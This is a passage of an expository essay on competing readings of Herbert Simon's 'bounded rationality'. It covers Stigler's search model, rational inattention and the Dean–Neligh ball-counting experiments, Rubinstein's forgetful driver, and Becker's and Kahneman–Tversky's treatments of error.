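"Rationality" has several meanings, and the meaning of "bounded rationality" depends on which one is meant. The Milwaukee managers fall short of the standard of expected utility maximisation but may be fully rational by Simon's procedural standard.

Some theories of rational behaviour depend in turn on bounded rationality. Sent (2005), in *Simplifying Herbert Simon*, observes that game theorists use bounded rationality to reach solutions they want but cannot obtain from fully rational players.

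The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the term allows more than one reading. Suppose two people play 100 rounds, and in each round they choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In round 100 there is no later cooperation to protect, so a player who wants points should defect. Both players can foresee this, which removes any reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. If each player is fully rational and certain that the other is too, they finish with 100 points each instead of the 300 each would have earned by cooperating throughout.

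Now suppose that neither player can count to 100. They can't plan to defect in the last round because they can't tell when it has come, so the argument for defecting in every round has no starting point. Each can cooperate for as long as the other does, and both can finish with 300. Their limited ability to count produces the outcome that most people would call reasonable. Whether these players are less rational than the ones who finish with 100 depends on whether "rational" refers to their ability to calculate or to how well they do.

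### The takeover claim

In the 2003 article that quotes Simon's scissors, Todd and Gigerenzer distinguish three conceptions of bounded rationality. Two of them, optimisation under constraints and irrationality, correspond to the maximisation and irrationality readings. They favour the third, ecological rationality, which is the fit between a heuristic and the environment where a person uses it.

In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2024) says that defenders of expected utility and related norms took over Simon's term to mean optimisation under constraints, while researchers on cognitive bias took it over to mean "the opposite, irrationality". He introduced the term "ecological rationality" in response to this "dual takeover".

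Gigerenzer acknowledges that he writes about this dispute as "a contestant, not an observer". His research group developed the study of ecological rationality, so it would benefit from a history in which everyone else misappropriated Simon's ideas. However, some evidence for that history comes from outside the group.

Sent, a historian of economics, discusses two economists. The macroeconomist Thomas Sargent tried to connect his own work to Simon's in a 1993 book, and the game theorist Robert Aumann encouraged models of bounded rationality in games. Sent describes attempts "to recruit a critic of neoclassical economics to strengthen the mainstream", which is close to what Gigerenzer alleges.

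The evidence on the psychologists' side is mainly statistical. *One Sentence at a Time* (Delcey, Goutsmedt and Truc, 2025) analysed nearly 290,000 economics articles published between 1900 and 2009, and used citation records to track individual works. Simon's 1955 paper was never cited by more than 0.2% of economics articles in a year. A 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose work on bias shaped modern behavioural economics, passed 1% by the late 2010s. Citations to Simon peaked during the rise of modern behavioural economics, which makes it hard to argue that its success reduced attention to his work.

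Delcey and colleagues consider three explanations for the late attention to Simon. Behavioural economists may have revived his research, they may have used his authority to support their own, or their critics may have cited him against them. Delcey and colleagues tentatively favour the second explanation, because no large and lasting research community formed around Simon's work in economics and recent discussions of rationality mostly use concepts and tools from behavioural economics. But citation counts cannot show what an author thought Simon meant, and they call for a closer reading of how economists cite him.

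The same data suggest how the different readings could arise without anyone trying to take over the term. "Bounded rationality" was already the most prominent expression in debates about the meaning of rationality by the 1970s, but it became common across economics only in the 1990s. By then, many economists would have known the mathematics of optimal search or the experiments on bias before they met Simon's phrase, and either gave them a ready meaning for it.

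### Can a vague term be misread?

Klaes and Sent, whom Barros quotes, saw "little indication of any convergence" on one meaning of bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now applies the term to a wide range of accounts, some of how people behave and others of how they should. An economist can define the phrase as maximisation with costs of thinking, and use it consistently, without misreading Simon. If someone attributes that view to Simon, however, they may be mistaken, and his texts can be used as evidence against the claim.

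Simon's own statements count against the strong forms of both readings. In his Nobel lecture he said that satisficing lets people choose "without the need of performing the impossible", by which he meant calculating the optimal amount of search, so he did not think people make that calculation. *Rationality, bounded* (2008), his entry in an economics dictionary, defines the term as "rational choice that takes into account the cognitive limitations of the decision-maker". That definition is hard to reconcile with the view that bounded rationality consists of errors, and so is his refusal to adopt Gary Becker's word "irrational" for the same behaviour.

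Some weaker claims can still be correctly attributed to Simon. He accepted that satisficing and optimising might sometimes produce the same result, and that people's simplified pictures of the world differ from reality in ways that affect what they do.

Gigerenzer's reading can be tested in the same way. Simon's 1956 paper and his image of the scissors support it well, but Gigerenzer also says that rationality consists in functioning well in the world, whereas Simon's 1976 procedural definition requires appropriate deliberation. A shopkeeper who follows an inherited pricing rule without thinking about it may do very well in her town. Her rule is rational there by Gigerenzer's standard, but it is less clear that she has been procedurally rational by Simon's definition.

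## Bounded rationality as maximisation with added costs

An economist can still model a person with limited knowledge as a maximiser by assigning a cost to information or thought, subtracting it from the pay-off, and assuming the person maximises what is left. In this model, someone who stops looking before finding the best option makes no mistake, because looking further would have cost more than it was worth.

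### Stigler's search rule

George Stigler published the classic version of this argument in *The Economics of Information* (1961), which starts from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets. Nobody knows all the prices in such a market, so a buyer has to ask different sellers, which Stigler called "search".

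In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who gets one quote pays $2.50 on average. With two quotes, the chance that both are $3 is a quarter, so the lowest price averages $2.25. A third quote brings the average down to $2.125 and a fourth to about $2.06. Each extra quote saves half as much as the one before.

Stigler's rule is to search until the expected saving from one more quote equals the cost of getting it. If getting a quote takes 10 cents' worth of time, the second and third are worth getting because they save 25 and 12.5 cents, but the fourth is not because it saves only about 6 cents. Someone buying ten units saves ten times as much from each quote and should get six quotes.

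The Chevrolet prices had a standard deviation of $42. If prices follow a bell curve, Stigler's figures imply that a second quote saves about $24 on average, a third $12, a fourth $8 and a tenth just over $2. A buyer whose time and travel cost $10 a visit should see three dealers. In 1982, Stigler told The Christian Science Monitor, in *A Stigler forte*, that after a buyer has seen five car dealers, the next fifteen might save only $5 or $10 altogether.

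The rule leads to testable predictions. People should search more when they are spending more. Tourists should pay higher prices than locals, even if they search optimally, because locals remember which sellers were cheap last time.

Stigler's buyer fixes the number of quotes in advance. In what McMillan and Rothschild call the classical search problem, the searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw and can decide after each one whether to continue. In the $2 and $3 market, this lowers the buyer's average total cost. A buyer who has heard only $3 can pay 10 cents for an even chance of saving $1, so the buyer should continue until a seller quotes $2. That takes two quotes on average, for an average total cost of $2.20. Taking the lowest of three quotes costs an average of $2.425, including the cost of the quotes.

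The improved rule looks exactly like satisficing with an aspiration level of $2. An observer in the shop could not tell a buyer who had calculated that threshold from one who just thought $2 was a fair price. As in the house sale, though, the buyer who calculated it had to know much more.

### Simon's complaint

In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon accepted the algebra, which he had used himself for the house sale, but objected that models like Stigler's treat the cost of information as a fact about the buyer's surroundings, like a bus fare, and place no new limits on the buyer's ability to reason. They also require more calculation. Besides working out supply and demand curves, as in the older theory, a producer must now work out what it would cost to know those curves more accurately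 and what the extra accuracy would be worth.

Stigler's car buyer doesn't know which dealer is cheapest, but does know how widely prices vary and what a visit costs, and can calculate the average lowest price among three dealers. Stigler acknowledged part of the difficulty when he wrote that someone entering a wholly new market would have "no idea of the rational amount of search", but he left that case for others to explore. He thought most buyers had a general sense of how much prices vary, which seems reasonable for frequent purchases such as groceries but less so for rare ones such as funerals.

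The complaint is stronger when the scarce resource is thought. A buyer can get some idea of what another quote is worth from the spread of prices, but it is much harder to know what a calculation will be worth before doing it. In Leonard Savage's example, a person bets on a remote digit of π. That person could price an hour of computing, but would still need some way to judge how much progress the hour would bring.

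### From perfect forecasts to limited attention

John Muth took economics in a different direction in the same year as Stigler. He had earlier worked with Simon, Charles Holt and Franco Modigliani to devise a rule for setting a factory's output when future sales are uncertain. They assumed quadratic costs, which made the best plan easy to compute because only the average forecast mattered. Simon regarded this as a useful simplification, but Muth used it as the model for rational expectations, the hypothesis that firms' forecasts are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If that is right, economists need not ask how firms make forecasts, and Simon remarked that Muth's hypothesis would "make process irrelevant".

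Thomas Sargent, who helped develop rational expectations, later adopted Simon's term. In his 1993 book *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, he replaced people who already know how the economy works with people who learn about it as an econometrician would, by fitting statistical models to past data. For example, a farmer might forecast next year's price by averaging all past prices. After prices of 10 and 14, the forecast is 12. If the next price is 18, the forecast rises to 14. If prices vary around a fixed average, the forecast will gradually approach it.

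Sargent's approach is closer to Simon's than Muth's is, because it describes a procedure that can go wrong along the way. But Sargent took the procedure from statistics rather than from observing how people forecast.

Christopher Sims, another macroeconomist, modelled people as having limited attention. Anyone can look up today's interest rate for free, but nobody can absorb all the information available to them. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can respond to what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, as defined in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. He recommended the resulting theory partly because it "looks enough like familiar dynamic rational expectations theories" to be practical. The resemblance made it easy for economists to adopt, but Simon had complained about this kind of resemblance.

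### Choosing how much to notice

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the only two possibilities have probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, the entropy is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). It is zero when one possibility is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when both are equally likely. The information someone acquires is the expected fall in their entropy.

A fixed capacity would stop people from learning more when more was at stake. Many later models therefore let them acquire as much information as they like at a price of λ (lambda) per unit. The person maximises

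expected utility − λ × information acquired

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines λ as the pay-off a person gives up for each unit of information.

Suppose Mara has to pick one of two phone plans. The better one is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and before she reads anything, each is equally likely to be the better one. If she reads enough to be right with probability *q*, her pay-off after the cost of reading is

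*q* − λ[ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Each small increase in *q* raises her expected prize by the same amount, and raises her costs by λ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) times that amount. She should stop where the two are equal, so λ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = 1, which gives

*q* = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

When λ is 0.5, Mara picks the better plan with probability 0.88. When λ is 1, the probability falls to 0.73.

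| What Mara does | Pay-off when λ = 0.5 | Pay-off when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks without reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reads the best amount | 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72 | 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62 |
| Reads until certain | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 |

With λ at 1, Mara picks the worse plan 27% of the time, and no other amount of reading would serve her better on average. A researcher who knew which plan was better would record many errors, but on the maximisation interpretation, Mara chose that error rate when she chose how much to read.

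Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), showed that the same pattern holds more generally. If *P*(*a*) is how often a person chooses option *a* across all circumstances and *u*(*a*) is what it would actually pay in the present ones, the chance of choosing it now is

*P*(*a*) e^(*u*(*a*)/λ) / Σ *P*(*b*) e^(*u*(*b*)/λ)

where the sum covers every option *b*. This is a version of the logit formula, which economists already used to analyse choices such as how people travel to work. They had usually put the formula's randomness down to differences in taste that they could not observe. Here it comes from limited attention.

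The change affects some predictions. Suppose a bus and a train are equally attractive, so half of travellers take each. If the bus company adds an identical second bus, the ordinary logit formula gives each vehicle a third of the travellers, even though train passengers have no new reason to switch. Matějka and McKay's version counts the two buses as a single option, so the train keeps its half.

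### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these ideas in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* by showing people 100 red and blue balls on a screen. Either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and subjects had to bet on which. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could have been right every time.

Dean and Neligh had 52 subjects answer 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. If the experimenters picked that question for payment, each point gave the subject a 1% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of the subjects, Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict with the theory that people maximise their reward minus some cost of attention.

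In this experiment, that theory requires only that a subject bet on 49 more often when there are 49 red balls than when there are 51, and that they not become less accurate as the reward rises. Someone who glances at the screen for a small prize and looks harder for a large one will meet both conditions, however they decide how hard to look. So will a satisficer who wants to feel surer when the prize is larger.

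Shannon's measure of cost leads to a much stricter prediction, because accuracy then depends only on the reward divided by λ. Accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies that λ is about 7. With the same λ, a reward of 95 points should have made mistakes rarer than one in 100,000. Actual accuracy was 75%, which implies a λ of about 86, twelve times as high for the same task. These accuracies are averages, and differences in cost between people could produce such a pattern on their own, but Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response to the reward than Shannon's measure implies, and 8 showed a significantly stronger one.

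A smaller experiment, with 28 subjects, produced better evidence that people choose how attentive to be. The subjects could take a safe 50 points or an alternative that paid slightly more if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were, so looking closely was hardly worth the trouble. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This made looking closely worthwhile, and subjects who found 51 red balls had a reason to choose the alternative they had previously passed over. When 51 balls were red, the share choosing that alternative rose from 28% to 56%.

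If attention were fixed, adding an option could not make people choose an existing one more often. Dean and Neligh based their experiment on a thought experiment by Matějka and McKay, so here the mathematics of maximisation led to a surprising prediction that proved correct.

In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dean and Neligh (2023) again concluded that people adjust their attention to incentives but that Shannon's measure does not describe the cost of attention. This is partly because the measure does not depend on how similar two things look, whereas people find it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50.

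Theorists have responded by changing the cost function while still assuming that people maximise. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) introduces a wider family of cost functions that includes Shannon's. It attributes the popularity of Shannon's measure largely to its ease of use, and adds that researchers rarely observe information costs directly, which makes assumptions about them hard to test.

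*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) identifies another gap in the standard formula, which counts only the information contained in the final choice. For example, a technician deciding which of two switches to flip may have to find out both which circuit has failed and how the panel is wired. The choice of switch doesn't show both facts, so the paper adds a cost for the information that can't be recovered from the choice.

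Other researchers are applying the theory to data from outside the laboratory. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) keeps Shannon's measure and applies it to games in which each player chooses what to learn. The 2026 paper on estimation lets λ vary with the situation, because clearly organised information may take very little effort to understand.

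More flexible costs are more realistic, but they make the theory easier to fit after the fact. Any accuracy between 50% and 100% corresponds to some λ, just as any price a house seller accepts corresponds to some aspiration level. The ball-counting experiment could count against Shannon's measure because it held the task fixed and changed the reward. A theorist who let λ rise with the reward could have fitted all four results perfectly without learning anything from them.

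### Costs that nobody knows

Critics of the maximisation reading object that people don't know the costs and benefits they supposedly balance. To decide how long to read about phone plans, Mara needs to know how much she would gain from reading, but she can't fully know that until she has done it. Simon made this point in 1955, and Stigler concedes a version of it in his remark about new markets.

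Economists usually reply that Mara only has to behave as if she knew. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of such as-if models in 1953, using the example of an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he could solve the equations of motion. He argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, and that economists should ask only whether its predictions are "good enough for the purpose in hand".

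Simon thought that economists who argued this way were not following their own theory. "They believe that businessmen maximize," he said, "but they know that economic theorists satisfice." He also denied that market behaviour was the only possible test, because researchers can watch people making decisions, even second by second. And he argued that the predictions often failed anyway. Studies of gambles and flood insurance had shown that people "do not even behave as if they had carried out those calculations".

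The flood insurance evidence is weaker against models with added costs than against plain expected utility. A homeowner who ignores a rare flood may have decided, reasonably or not, that the risk was not worth investigating. But anyone who offers this explanation has to show that the cost of investigating was large enough to deter homeowners, and that they give the risk more attention when more is at stake.

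Simon accepted that unrealistic theories can be useful within limits. The simple law of falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it works well when air makes little difference but is unsuitable for predicting how fast something sinks in molasses. By that standard, as-if maximisation predicts the direction of changes in attention well, but with Shannon's costs it predicts their size badly.

### A harder problem than the original

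Adding costs can also make a person's problem harder than the original one, which they were supposed to be unable to solve. Mara would otherwise read until she knew which plan was better, but now she has to compare every possible way of learning about the plans, including the ways she will reject.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) collects models of people with various limitations, including a driver with a poor memory. The first exit on his motorway leads to a dangerous area and the second leads home, so he should turn off at the second. But the junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to him, the dangerous area 0, and missing both exits 1 because of the long drive back. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. His best plan is to randomise, driving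 on with probability ⅔ at each junction. He then gets home with probability ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9 and misses both exits with probability 4/9, for an average of 4 × 2/9 + 4/9 ≈ 1.33.

A driver with a normal memory never has to work that out. A worse problem is that the forgetful driver may come to prefer a different plan when he reaches a junction, even though he has learned nothing new.

In a review of the book, Daniel Friedman (1998) noted that its models of bounded rationality tended to be more complicated than the models they replaced, and asked how people with such limited minds could cope with them. Rubinstein answered that people are limited in their everyday routines but choose those routines very carefully. Daniel Friedman thought it more plausible that people acquire good routines through learning or evolution.

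That would remove much of the difficulty, because the decision-maker would not have to solve the harder problem. A shopper could try stopping after two, three or six quotes, notice which habit worked out cheapest, and settle on roughly the number that Stigler's rule recommends. Sadrieh (1999), also reviewing Rubinstein, asked why players in one of the book's models would solve a problem at least as hard as the one in ordinary game theory. If the players reach their behaviour by trial and error, only the theorist has to solve that problem.

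But trial and error needs many trials, quick feedback and stable conditions. People buy groceries every week but a car perhaps once every several years, and they never find out what the dealers they skipped would have charged. Simon observed that in several theories of the firm, learning would move firms towards maximum profit if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but that in these theories conditions generally do not. Even when conditions are stable, trial and error can only find the best of the habits that people have tried.

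### Deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, so does deciding how much to think. Suppose Mara has to pick a phone plan. She could first work out how long to spend comparing plans, and before that, how long to spend working that out. A model that adds a cost for comparing plans, but assumes she can find the optimal comparison time without effort, only moves her unlimited powers of calculation up one level. Adding a cost for that calculation creates a further level, and so on without end.

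The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of the case for bounded rationality. Barton Lipman had shown in 1991 that, under certain assumptions, a theorist can combine the endless series of problems into one larger, solvable problem, so optimal thinking about thinking need not be a contradiction. This doesn't reduce Mara's work, since the combined problem contains all the others.

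Most economists stop at the first level. They can defend this because it yields predictions without a theory of how people decide how much to search or look. Stigler's rule predicts that tourists will overpay, and rational inattention predicted that adding an option would make an ignored one more popular.

The stakes may also shrink at higher levels. In the phone example with λ at 0.5, Mara loses 1 by picking the wrong plan but only about 0.06 by reading everything instead of the ideal amount. Ignoring the higher levels then does little harm to a prediction. The defence is weaker for problems like chess, where most of the work is thinking about the problem.

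At some point a person has to stop deliberating and follow a rule that they have not shown to be optimal. Mara might spend half an hour comparing phone plans because that seems about right. An economist can still describe her as maximising, but she chose the half-hour by the kind of rough judgement that Simon wanted to study.

### Models or evidence

Rubinstein sent Simon a draft of *Modeling Bounded Rationality* and printed Simon's criticism, with his own reply, as the last chapter. Simon's main complaint was that "at the moment we don't need more models". He asked instead for evidence about which models were worth building and testing.

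Rubinstein answered that he was not trying to predict behaviour. He thought economic models should establish "linkages" between the ideas people use in everyday thinking about economic situations, much as models in mathematical logic do. He judged a model by whether its concepts were natural and led to interesting conclusions. The example of the forgetful driver does well by that standard, because it leads to the surprising conclusion that tossing a weighted coin could help a person with a bad memory. Simon would have wanted evidence that forgetful drivers behave this way.

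Rubinstein also pointed out that researchers in Simon's tradition had not tested all of their own models. That was a fair reply, and Sadrieh agreed with it, but added that these researchers intend their models to be tested in experiments, whereas Rubinstein did not build his for that purpose.

Daniel Friedman thought Simon had the stronger case, though he hoped that a wider range of models would help the empirical work too. Shalizi, in *O Docta Simplicitas!* (1999), was "flabbergasted" that Rubinstein could develop his models so carefully and care so little whether their basic ideas were true. But Shalizi also explained that maximisation attracts theorists because a problem usually has one optimum but many ways to satisfice. Without evidence, a theorist who gives up the optimum has little basis for choosing among them.

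Rational inattention has since moved some way towards what Simon asked for. Its mathematics is as abstract as anything in Rubinstein's book, but Dean and Neligh used it to work out what to measure, and then used the measurements to reject the theory's most popular version.

### What the conversion leaves out

Simon knew that his theory could be rewritten as maximisation. In his 1976 essay, he discussed methods that stop calculating when a solution is good enough, and allowed that "we can formally view these as optimizing procedures" by adding a cost of computation and working out the best moment to stop. But he thought the problem had changed, and the task was now "devising practicable computation procedures for making reasonable choices".

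He had seen this in business. After the Second World War, several large American corporations invited young economists into their offices for a month or more to observe. The businessmen already knew that spending on advertising should stop when another dollar brings in less than a dollar. They needed a way to find out what another dollar would bring in, or a sensible way to set the budget if nobody could find out. Adding the cost of finding out to the formula is correct, but it requires another number they don't have.

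The maximisation reading keeps much of Simon's theory. In both, knowledge and attention are scarce, people can be sensible without finding the best option, and they search harder when more is at stake. The maximisation reading also turns these ideas into testable predictions, which Simon's early papers mostly did not do.

Maximisation with added costs accounts less well for how people find options. Stigler's sellers are all available to be asked, and both of Mara's phone plans are already on the list. Simon's chooser may not know that a neighbour drives across town every morning, and may respond to a bad set of options by inventing another option. It is hard to estimate the value of a search when you don't know what you are looking for. Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis, two later programmes that also use maximisation, at least focus more on procedures.

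The reading also makes it difficult to say that anyone thought badly. Simon allowed that people might use worse methods than they were capable of. But if a model can assign each person whatever cost of thinking fits their behaviour, someone who gives up too soon is treated as having a high cost. Some behaviour still contradicts the theory. A fifth of Dean and Neligh's subjects significantly violated its conditions, mostly by becoming less accurate when the reward rose. But a single choice usually isn't enough to contradict it. Mara may take a longer route because she planned sensibly and stopped, or because she was too angry to plan at all. If the model assigns her a high enough cost of thinking while angry, both drives count as optimal.

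## Bounded rationality as a record of errors

A model that adds costs of thinking will rarely show that anyone chose badly. People who accept the irrationality reading, by contrast, find error too readily. They also start from the choice a perfect maximiser would make, but they leave out the costs of information and thought, and treat the whole gap between that choice and the actual one as error.

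Few researchers have defended this view in full. Gary Becker's definition led him to something like it, psychologists supplied most of the evidence for it, and popular writers stated it most bluntly.

### Becker's irrational shoppers

In his 1962 article on "irrational behavior", Becker used the term for "any deviation from utility maximization". Simon pointed out in his Nobel lecture that this turns bounded rationality into irrationality. That conclusion follows from the definition and needs no evidence, because someone who takes a good-enough option when a better one exists has deviated from maximisation.

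Becker wanted to derive the law of demand, that people buy less of something when its price rises, without assuming that they are rational (Langlois, 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). He was not criticising anyone. Shoppers can buy less when the price rises without weighing anything up. Suppose some shoppers each have €60 a month and pick at random how much of it to spend on coffee. They spend €30 on average, which buys 15 cups at €2. If the price rises to €3, they still spend €30 on average but get only 10 cups. Habit can have the same effect. A shopper who always bought 25 cups at €2 can't go on doing so at €3, because they would cost €75.

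The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers were still price takers, who accept market prices as given. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) quotes Becker's conclusion that economic theory is "much more compatible with irrational behavior than had been previously suspected", but shows that this fails when people's mistakes are correlated. A bias that most people share would not average out as the random coffee buyers' unrelated mistakes do, which is one reason economists had to take the later research on biases seriously.

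Simon and Becker agreed about the facts but described them in different terms. Simon remarked that Becker could "scarcely be regarded as a hostile witness for the classical theory", and cited his result to show that demand falling as price rises is no evidence of maximisation.

The choice of word still matters. In the house sale, a seller with a fixed aspiration of 160 had an expected price 0.4% below that of the best possible plan, while a seller with an aspiration of 110 had one 11% below. Both sellers are irrational under Becker's definition, regardless of how they arrived at their aspirations.

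### From a wrong answer to an irrational person

The experimental case for irrationality is longer than Becker's. It has six steps:

1. Choose a norm, such as a rule of probability.
2. Set people a task for which the norm has a correct answer.
3. Record a systematic departure from that answer.
4. Attribute the departure to a heuristic.
5. Call the result bounded rationality.
6. Conclude that people are irrational.

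*A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998) gives an everyday example that can be used to test these steps. People tend to think a car accident is more likely if they have recently seen one. They are using the availability heuristic, which means judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind.

Before calling this a bias, a researcher needs a norm that fits the situation. Suppose Mara has just moved to a new town and drives through a junction she knows nothing about. Half of the town's junctions are safe, with a crash in one week out of fifty, and half are dangerous, with a crash in one week out of five. She should begin by putting the chance of a crash in any week at 11%, the average of 2% and 20%. If she sees a crash in her first week, the probability that the junction is dangerous rises to

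0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 10/11

and the chance of a crash the following week becomes 10/11 × 20% + 1/11 × 2% ≈ 18%. By the rules of probability, then, she should raise her estimate from 11% to 18%. A researcher who expected her to stay at 11% would record a bias that isn't there. The case for an error would be much better if she raised it to 40%, or if she already had ten years of accident records for that junction.

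The departure also has to be systematic. If some people guess too high and others too low by similar amounts, the group has no bias. The researcher also has to know what question people thought they were answering. In Simon's example of the X and O sequence, people were looking for a pattern in a sequence that the experimenter knew had none.

Attributing the departure to a heuristic requires separate evidence. Mara's higher estimate fits the availability heuristic, but it also fits the calculation above. To tell them apart, a researcher could vary how vividly people remember the crash without changing what they learn from it about the junction, for example by comparing drivers who saw it with drivers who read a reliable report of it. Without such evidence, "availability" may only name the result. Gigerenzer recalls giving a critical talk at Stanford in 1990, to which Amos Tversky replied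 that he himself had no theory or hypotheses, only empirical generalisations. This is an opponent's recollection, but if accurate, it would mean that the heuristics summarised what people do without explaining it.

A researcher who calls a result bounded rationality in Simon's sense has to trace it to a limit on knowledge, time or computing power, which is harder than it looks. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students gave the wrong price for a ball when told that a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The students could certainly do the arithmetic, and Kahneman attributes the errors to people checking their intuitive answers only lightly. If attention is a scarce resource, like time, light checking can count as bounded rationality. Otherwise the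 students had the ability they needed and didn't use it, which Simon's theory allows for but was not mainly designed to explain.

To conclude that people are irrational, one must also show that they could have done better with the abilities they had and that the improvement would have been worth the trouble. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that behavioural economists have done far more to document departures than to measure how much worse off they leave people. Its example is a 1981 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. People's choices changed dramatically when the same options were worded differently. But both options save 200 lives on average, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by switching. The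 experiment refutes the assumption that wording doesn't matter, but it didn't measure what people preferred, so it doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off by their own standards.

Evidence that people made a mistake also doesn't establish that they are irrational. Researchers on bias often choose tasks on which they expect people to go wrong, just as vision researchers use optical illusions. Illusions can reveal how sight works, but they can't be used to estimate how often people misjudge distances in everyday life.

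### What Tversky and Kahneman claimed

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the founding statement of the heuristics-and-biases programme, takes only some of these steps. It describes three heuristics: availability, representativeness and adjustment from an anchor. People use representativeness when they judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. In adjustment from an anchor, they start from a number they already have and move up or down.

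Tversky and Kahneman called these heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", a description Simon could have applied to satisficing. They added that the heuristics lead to systematic and predictable errors, but did not use the word "irrational" in their abstract.

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea by comparing it with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how clearly they can see an object. This generally works, because distant objects look less sharp. But they noted that it makes people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. The example easily meets the early requirements of the argument, because anyone can measure the true distance, the errors are predictable, and researchers can change the visibility to test the explanation. Yet few people would call a driver irrational for misjudging the distance to a hill in fog.

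The comparison is weaker for many judgements of probability, because researchers often have nothing to measure. If someone says that a business has a 70% chance of surviving the year and it fails, the estimate may still have been good. Researchers have to score the judgement by its consistency with other judgements, or against a calculation from information supplied in the experiment, and both methods require assumptions that people might reasonably reject.

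By 2003, Kahneman was using Simon's term in the title of his Nobel lecture. He credited Simon with proposing "much earlier" that decision makers are boundedly rational, and said that he and Tversky had tried to map this bounded rationality by exploring the systematic biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones in rational-agent models. Like Simon's early account, theirs describes bounded rationality by what it falls short of, though in much more detail.

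Besides recording errors, Kahneman's lecture sets out a theory of how people think, in which fast, effortless intuition produces most judgements and slower reasoning sometimes corrects them. Intuition can also be excellent, and he gives the examples of a chess master who sees a forced win while walking past the board and a nurse who notices the first signs of heart failure. He concluded that the main characteristic of people is "not that they reason poorly but that they often act intuitively". Economists often complained that psychologists listed errors without offering a coherent alternative to the rational-agent model, a complaint he thought only partly justified.

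He also proposed a better test for a mistake than Becker's. Under his test, an intuitive judgement is a mistake if it conflicts with a rule that the person would endorse. The students who priced the ball at 10 cents would presumably accept that they had made a mistake once someone showed them the sum. But a house seller who learns that a better set of thresholds existed might reply that nobody could have been expected to calculate it.

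In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman objected to the word "irrational". He wrote that he often cringed when people credited him and Tversky with showing that human choices are irrational, because the two had shown only that the rational-agent model describes people badly. To him, the word suggested impulsiveness, strong emotion and a stubborn refusal to listen to reason. Simon had attributed a similar usage to psychologists in 1976.

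Kahneman and Tversky had been less gentle in a 1971 paper, from which Gigerenzer quotes the words "indefensible" and "ludicrous". But that paper was about research psychologists who expected too much from small samples, even though they had training in statistics and good reason to apply it.

### Rational shortcuts and predictable mistakes

Jolls and colleagues brought bounded rationality into the economic study of law. They cited Simon's 1955 paper and described the idea as "the obvious fact that human cognitive abilities are not infinite". Simon could have agreed with this description, and with their point that people make lists and use rules of thumb because they have limited computing skills and poor memories.

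Jolls and colleagues also said that people sometimes respond rationally to their limits by minimising the combined costs of making decisions and making errors, which is the maximisation reading. But a rational shortcut "can produce predictable mistakes", and they sorted the results into two kinds of departure from the standard model: judgements that differ from unbiased forecasts, and decisions that violate the axioms of expected utility theory. They did not use search or aspiration levels in this classification.

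So the two readings that Gigerenzer calls opposites appear on the same page. They are compatible because both start from the same optimum. An economist can use the time and effort that thinking takes to explain why people adopt a rule of thumb, and the list of biases to describe where the rule fails.

Jolls and colleagues said that using a rule of thumb may be rational because it saves thinking time, even though the resulting forecasts will differ from those of the standard model. They did not conclude that people are irrational. They also used "bounded rationality" more narrowly than Becker used "irrational", putting failures of self-control under "bounded willpower" and concern for other people under "bounded self-interest". A smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette therefore belongs in a different category from a driver who overestimates the risk of a crash. They aimed to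 make economic predictions about law more accurate, and compared their additions to the way economists had learned to model people with imperfect information.

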